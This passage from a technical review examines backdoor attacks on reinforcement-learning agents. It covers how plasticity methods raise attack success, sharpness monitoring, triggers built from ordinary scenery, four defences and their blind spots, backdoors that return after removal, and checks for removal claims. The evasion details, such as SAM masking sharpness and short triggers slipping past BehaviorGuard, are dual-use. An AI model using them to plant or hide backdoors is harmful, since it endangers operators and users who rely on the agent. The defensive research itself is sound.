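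Results for some robots changed much more than the average. On Half Cheetah without an intervention, TrojDRL failed completely, with an ASR of 0.000 and a BTP of 0.340. With PLASTIC, ASR was 0.791 and BTP was 1.000, so the agent performed its task well and usually responded to the trigger. On Hopper, ASR was even higher, but BTP was only 0.153, so a customer would probably reject the agent.

SAM seems to be the common factor. On the robots, all three combinations that included it raised ASR from 0.178 with no intervention to between 0.368 and 0.418. In the worst case, BTP was also high, at 0.915. The two combinations without SAM had slightly lower ASRs than no intervention, at 0.125 and 0.165. ReDo's part in the PLASTIC result is unknown because the study did not test layer normalisation and SAM together without ReDo.

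Ma and colleagues also propose checking combinations before deployment by adding up how far apart the methods are in their average ranks for weight magnitude, effective rank and sharpness. A larger total is meant to signal greater risk. The totals rose with ASR for the three combinations with SAM on the robot tasks, but that is only three data points, and in the other task groups the same combinations raised or lowered ASR by less than 0.05. A provider would learn more by testing each combination on their own task.

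The version of PLASTIC they tested also differs from the original. Lee and colleagues' version combined SAM and layer normalisation with periodic resets of the network's last layers and CReLU, an activation function that passes on both the positive and the negative part of a neuron's input. It did not use ReDo. Re-initialising whole layers might disrupt a backdoor more than resetting a few neurons, so the warning may not apply to the original method.

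The original version greatly improved performance on the tasks it was made for, raising the typical score in Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience from 0.26 to 0.42 of human level. Ma and colleagues' version changed BTP by only −0.002 in their clean runs, so an engineer with similar tasks would take on the risk for no gain in performance.

### Sharpness as a warning sign

Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring sharpness during training and investigating sudden spikes or drops, because backdoors affected it far more than they affected the other two measures. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) also found a link between backdoors and sharpness, in image classifiers. They followed four attacks on CIFAR-10, and the backdoored networks became much sharper than a clean one as they learned both the task and the backdoor.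 They attribute this to having to fit two kinds of data at once. Their proof shows only that the upper bound on sharpness is higher with a backdoor, so the sharpness itself need not be higher.

Ma and colleagues present monitoring as a research direction rather than a finished detector. One difficulty they name is that the scale of sharpness varies enormously between tasks. Values ranged from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one Hopper task and from about −25,800 to 36,400 in one Half Cheetah task, so no single threshold could work for both. A provider could compare each run with earlier clean runs on the same task, if it has any it trusts.

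Researchers also do not yet fully understand what else causes abnormal sharpness. Loss of plasticity may be one cause, since Lyle and colleagues found it closely connected to changes in curvature. A long, clean training run might therefore set off false alarms. Most of the seven methods made backdoored agents even sharper, but SAM flattened them, so a backdoored agent trained with SAM could look normal.

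Monitoring also requires access to the training run. Someone who downloads a finished agent cannot see earlier spikes and can examine only the final weights. They would probably measure sharpness on clean experience, but Ma and colleagues trace the abnormal values to triggered states and their altered rewards. If those states create most of the sharpness, this measurement could miss it.

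## Backdoors that survive resets, and how removal is judged (2022–2026)

A reset changes only the weights of the neurons it selects, so a backdoor can survive in other neurons or outside the network. In 2025, Vyas and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a component of the training system outside the policy's weights can survive full retraining as long as that component stays in use. Resetting some of the neurons cannot do better, because full retraining already replaces every weight. The defender would have to replace the compromised component with a copy from a trusted source and then train again.

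### Triggers made of ordinary scenery

Many triggers are objects that don't belong in the scene, such as a white square in the corner of a game screen. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, instead built triggers from things the agent sees all the time. In Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall with a ball, the trigger was a gap in the wall that normal play could not produce. In a grid world where the agent must get past lava to reach a goal, the trigger was lava squares arranged in a cross.

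An agent needs neurons that respond to tiles or lava for its ordinary task. If a backdoor builds on those neurons, they are also active on clean states, so ReDo would not reset them. This is a prediction, because Vyas and colleagues did not measure dormancy. They did compare the activations of 256 neurons in the grid-world agent's policy network with the trigger in view and with the goal in view. The activations differed significantly for some neurons and hardly at all for others.

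They used such differences to build a detector that monitors the neurons while the agent runs. It first records activations over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for them, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then raises an alarm if too many activations fall outside this range. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without it, for an F1 score of 0.94. The paper gives the best area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results.

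A real defender would probably do worse, because the researchers compared nine ranges and 80 alarm thresholds using episodes that contained the trigger, which a defender does not have. Most alarms would also be false if attacks were rare. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 3% of alarms would be genuine.

A cross of lava is an unusual sight for any agent, so the detector might also raise an alarm for an agent without a backdoor. Running the detector on a benign agent would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor rather than from the lava cross itself. An alarm could be useful either way, for example to hand control to a human, but it leaves the backdoor in the network.

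### Defences that do not reset neurons

Other defences filter the agent's inputs, override its actions or retrain it against a reconstructed trigger. The table compares four of them, with one result each from tests in which the trigger was present:

| Method | What the defender needs | Changes the weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State projection (2022) | Clean states | No | Breakout score rose from 33 to 221 |
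| SHINE (2024) | The weights, and runs in which the trigger appeared | Yes | Pong score rose from −0.010 to 0.728 |
| BehaviorGuard (2026) | The agent's action probabilities, and records of normal runs | No | Breakout score rose from 33 to 518 |
| Plan2Cleanse (2026) | A simulator | No | Humanoid win rate rose from 34.7% to 53.3% |

Only the two Breakout results are directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues measured both on the same agents.

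#### State projection

Bharti and colleagues published state projection in 2022. As Vyas and colleagues describe it, the defender collects clean states and finds the main directions in which they vary. If these directions are the columns of a matrix E, the method replaces each new state s, measured from the average clean state, with

$$\hat{s} = E E^\top s$$

This deletes any part of the state that lies outside the clean directions. In Breakout, it removed a white square in the corner but not the missing-tile trigger, because gaps in the wall are part of the normal variation between states. The agent's score with the missing-tile trigger did not improve.

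The projection can also delete details that the agent needs. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it lowered the agent's Breakout score without the trigger from 445 to 212. In the Breakout test by Chen, Chin and colleagues, the score fell only from 22.93 to 21.46, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

#### SHINE

SHINE looks for the trigger in recordings of failed runs. It picks out the time steps that best explain each failure, then hides as much of the input at those steps as it can without changing the agent's action. The part that remains visible is probably the trigger. SHINE then retrains the agent in the environment where the trigger appears.

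Yuan and colleagues found that 20 failed runs were enough to identify a trigger. But the method can start only after an attack has succeeded, which may be too late for a car or a drone.

#### BehaviorGuard

BehaviorGuard does not look for the trigger. It checks whether the agent's action probabilities have moved away from their usual values. If the agent gives action k the probability $p_{t,k}$ at step t, and that probability has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in normal runs, the drift score is

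$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}\right)^2$$

where ε prevents division by zero. A score counts as abnormal if it is higher than 95% of the scores from normal runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, the method starts to replace the agent's action, with a probability of one half at each step, by the most common action at the same point in normal runs.

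A trigger that disturbs the agent for fewer than five steps would therefore go uncorrected, although a single wrong action can cause a crash. The replacement action depends on the time step, not on what the agent currently sees, so it may be a bad choice in tasks that unfold differently each time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need recalibrating when conditions change, and they have not tested it against attackers who try to keep the drift small.

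#### Plan2Cleanse

Plan2Cleanse works without access to the agent's weights. It searches in a simulator for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent fail. When a real opponent makes a similar move, the method simulates several responses and picks the one with the highest expected return. In the Humanoid contest, choosing a response this way takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

The resulting win rate of 53.3% was higher than the 47.0% of a benign agent without the defence, so some of the improvement may come from planning ahead, which could help any agent. A benign agent with the same planning would be a fairer comparison. In a second contest, between simulated ants, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3%, while an older method that retrains the agent reached 40.3%.

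State projection, BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse all leave the backdoor in the weights, so the backdoor works again if someone copies the agent and runs it without the defence. A successful reset would not have this weakness, but its success is harder to verify.

### Relearning after removal

A defence can reduce attack success rate (ASR) almost to zero while much of the backdoor remains in the network. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues tested five defences for image classifiers, including the SAM fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues. All five reduced ASR to a very low level. The researchers then trained the classifiers for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label.

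The backdoor quickly returned whichever defence was used. ASR recovered to an average of about 82% after a leading pruning method and 85% after a leading fine-tuning method. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training. The difference suggests that the defended networks still retained part of what they had learned about the trigger.

More lasting removal is possible if the defender knows the trigger. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on images with the true trigger and the correct labels, the attack success rate (ASR) hardly recovered after further training. In one group of CIFAR-10 tests, it rose from 1.3% to 2.2%.

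To find out why the other defences did worse, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the defended one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

With most defences, ASR rose above 20% when somewhat more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the true trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until that share exceeded 80%. Most defences had apparently moved the weights just far enough to switch the backdoor off.

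Min and colleagues therefore propose a method that pushes the weights further away. Each update uses the gradient from a point slightly closer to the backdoored network:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert}\right)$$

This resembles a SAM update with a different search direction. The training data include correctly labelled examples containing a reconstructed trigger. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, the attack success rate after further training was 4.6%.

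Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on agents after neuron resets. ReDo should do well if it resets every neuron the backdoor needs. If it misses some, those neurons could help the agent relearn the backdoor. However, ReDo is meant to improve learning in general, so a reset agent might learn any new response quickly. Fast relearning is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it is faster than in a never-poisoned agent given the same resets.

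### What fine-tuning does on its own

Most removal methods include some fine-tuning, which can change both ASR and ordinary performance, depending on the data. In the BIRD tests, fine-tuning in a clean environment did almost nothing against backdoors. Yuan and colleagues instead retrained agents where the trigger still appeared, so they could learn from the real reward that the target action was a mistake. In Space Invaders, this retraining alone raised the score with the trigger from 108 to 639, close to the undefended agent's 685 without the trigger. In Pong, the score rose only from −0.010 to 0.032. A reset method tested only on Space Invaders could therefore look successful even if the resets did nothing.

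Fine-tuning can also hide the damage a defence does. To measure this, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, apply each defence to a second network, which they call a never-poisoned twin. The twin has the same training recipe and random seed as the backdoored network but essentially no poisoned data. (The software they used does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins saw up to ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor.) With Q for accuracy on clean images and D for the defence, the two costs are

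$$\text{reported cost} = Q(\text{poisoned}) - Q(D(\text{poisoned}))$$

$$\text{tare} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q(D(\text{twin}))$$

The name comes from the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts. For one standard attack on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning appeared to improve the poisoned network's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, but it lowered the twin's accuracy by 1.05 points. Another defence, ABL, lowered the twin's accuracy by 33 points. The twins started out about two points more accurate than the poisoned networks, so the difference between a defence's effects on the two is not due only to removing the backdoor.

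Xu and colleagues traced some of the apparent improvements to a training setting. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller steps, which helps a network settle. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used set of attacks and defences, training ended before the steps began to shrink. This left the networks under-trained, and fine-tuning then completed their training. With one of these attacks, three defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the setting, the same defences lowered it by an average of 0.78 points. Two of the 48 defence papers they read in full had relied on such networks to claim no loss of accuracy.

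An agent whose training stopped early could mislead researchers in the same way. Fine-tuning might raise its return by as much as the resets lower it, and BTP would then make the resets appear harmless.

Yuan and colleagues also applied SHINE to never-poisoned agents. In Pong, the score with the trigger present went from 0.816 to 0.818, so SHINE's large gain on backdoored agents does not come from generally better play. In Breakout, the never-poisoned agent gained 5.5 points and the backdoored one 12.2, so retraining alone might explain almost half of the improvement. The trigger also lowered the never-poisoned agent's Breakout score by 8.0 points, compared with 5.9 for the backdoored agent. The trigger patch may have disrupted both agents' play regardless of any backdoor, in which case the Breakout test would be weak evidence that SHINE removes one.

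Such controls are uncommon. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

Abad and colleagues' own experiments on image classifiers show why low ASR is not enough. On CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, a defence called AIBD brought ASR to 0.0%, but accuracy was only 3.5%, and it was just as poor without an attack. The experiments used each defence's default settings, which may have been unfair to some of them. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied greatly for more than half, so a single successful run is weak evidence.

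### Checks for a claim of removal

These problems suggest six checks for any claim that resetting dormant neurons removes a backdoor. Researchers should run them on several agents with different random seeds:

1. **True trigger.** Measure ASR and return with the trigger that the attacker planted, not with a reconstruction of it.
2. **Clean performance.** Measure BTP before the reset, immediately after it and again after fine-tuning, so that later training cannot hide the damage.
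3. **Fine-tuning without resets.** Give a copy of the backdoored agent the same amount of training on the same clean experience, but leave its neurons alone.
4. **Random resets.** In another copy, reset the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer, then fine-tune it in the same way.
5. **A never-poisoned agent.** Apply the full treatment to an agent with the same training but no poisoned experience. Its BTP shows what the treatment costs, and its response to the trigger shows how often a clean agent takes the target action anyway.
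6. **Relearning speed.** Give the treated agent and the never-poisoned one the same small amount of triggered experience, and count the updates each needs to reach a given ASR.

The third and fourth checks make it possible to separate the causes of a fall in ASR. Suppose a backdoored agent has an ASR of 0.95. Its ASR is 0.60 after fine-tuning alone, 0.45 after random resets with fine-tuning, and 0.10 after resets of dormant neurons with fine-tuning. Of the total fall of 0.85, fine-tuning accounts for 0.35, resetting any neurons for another 0.15, and choosing dormant neurons for the remaining 0.35.

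Relearning speed should also be compared with that of a never-poisoned agent. If the never-poisoned agent takes 10,000 updates to reach an ASR of 0.5 and the treated agent takes 2,000, the treated agent has probably kept part of the backdoor. Similar speeds would be good evidence of removal if both agents perform equally well on clean states. Otherwise, the treated agent might be slow only because the resets have damaged it.
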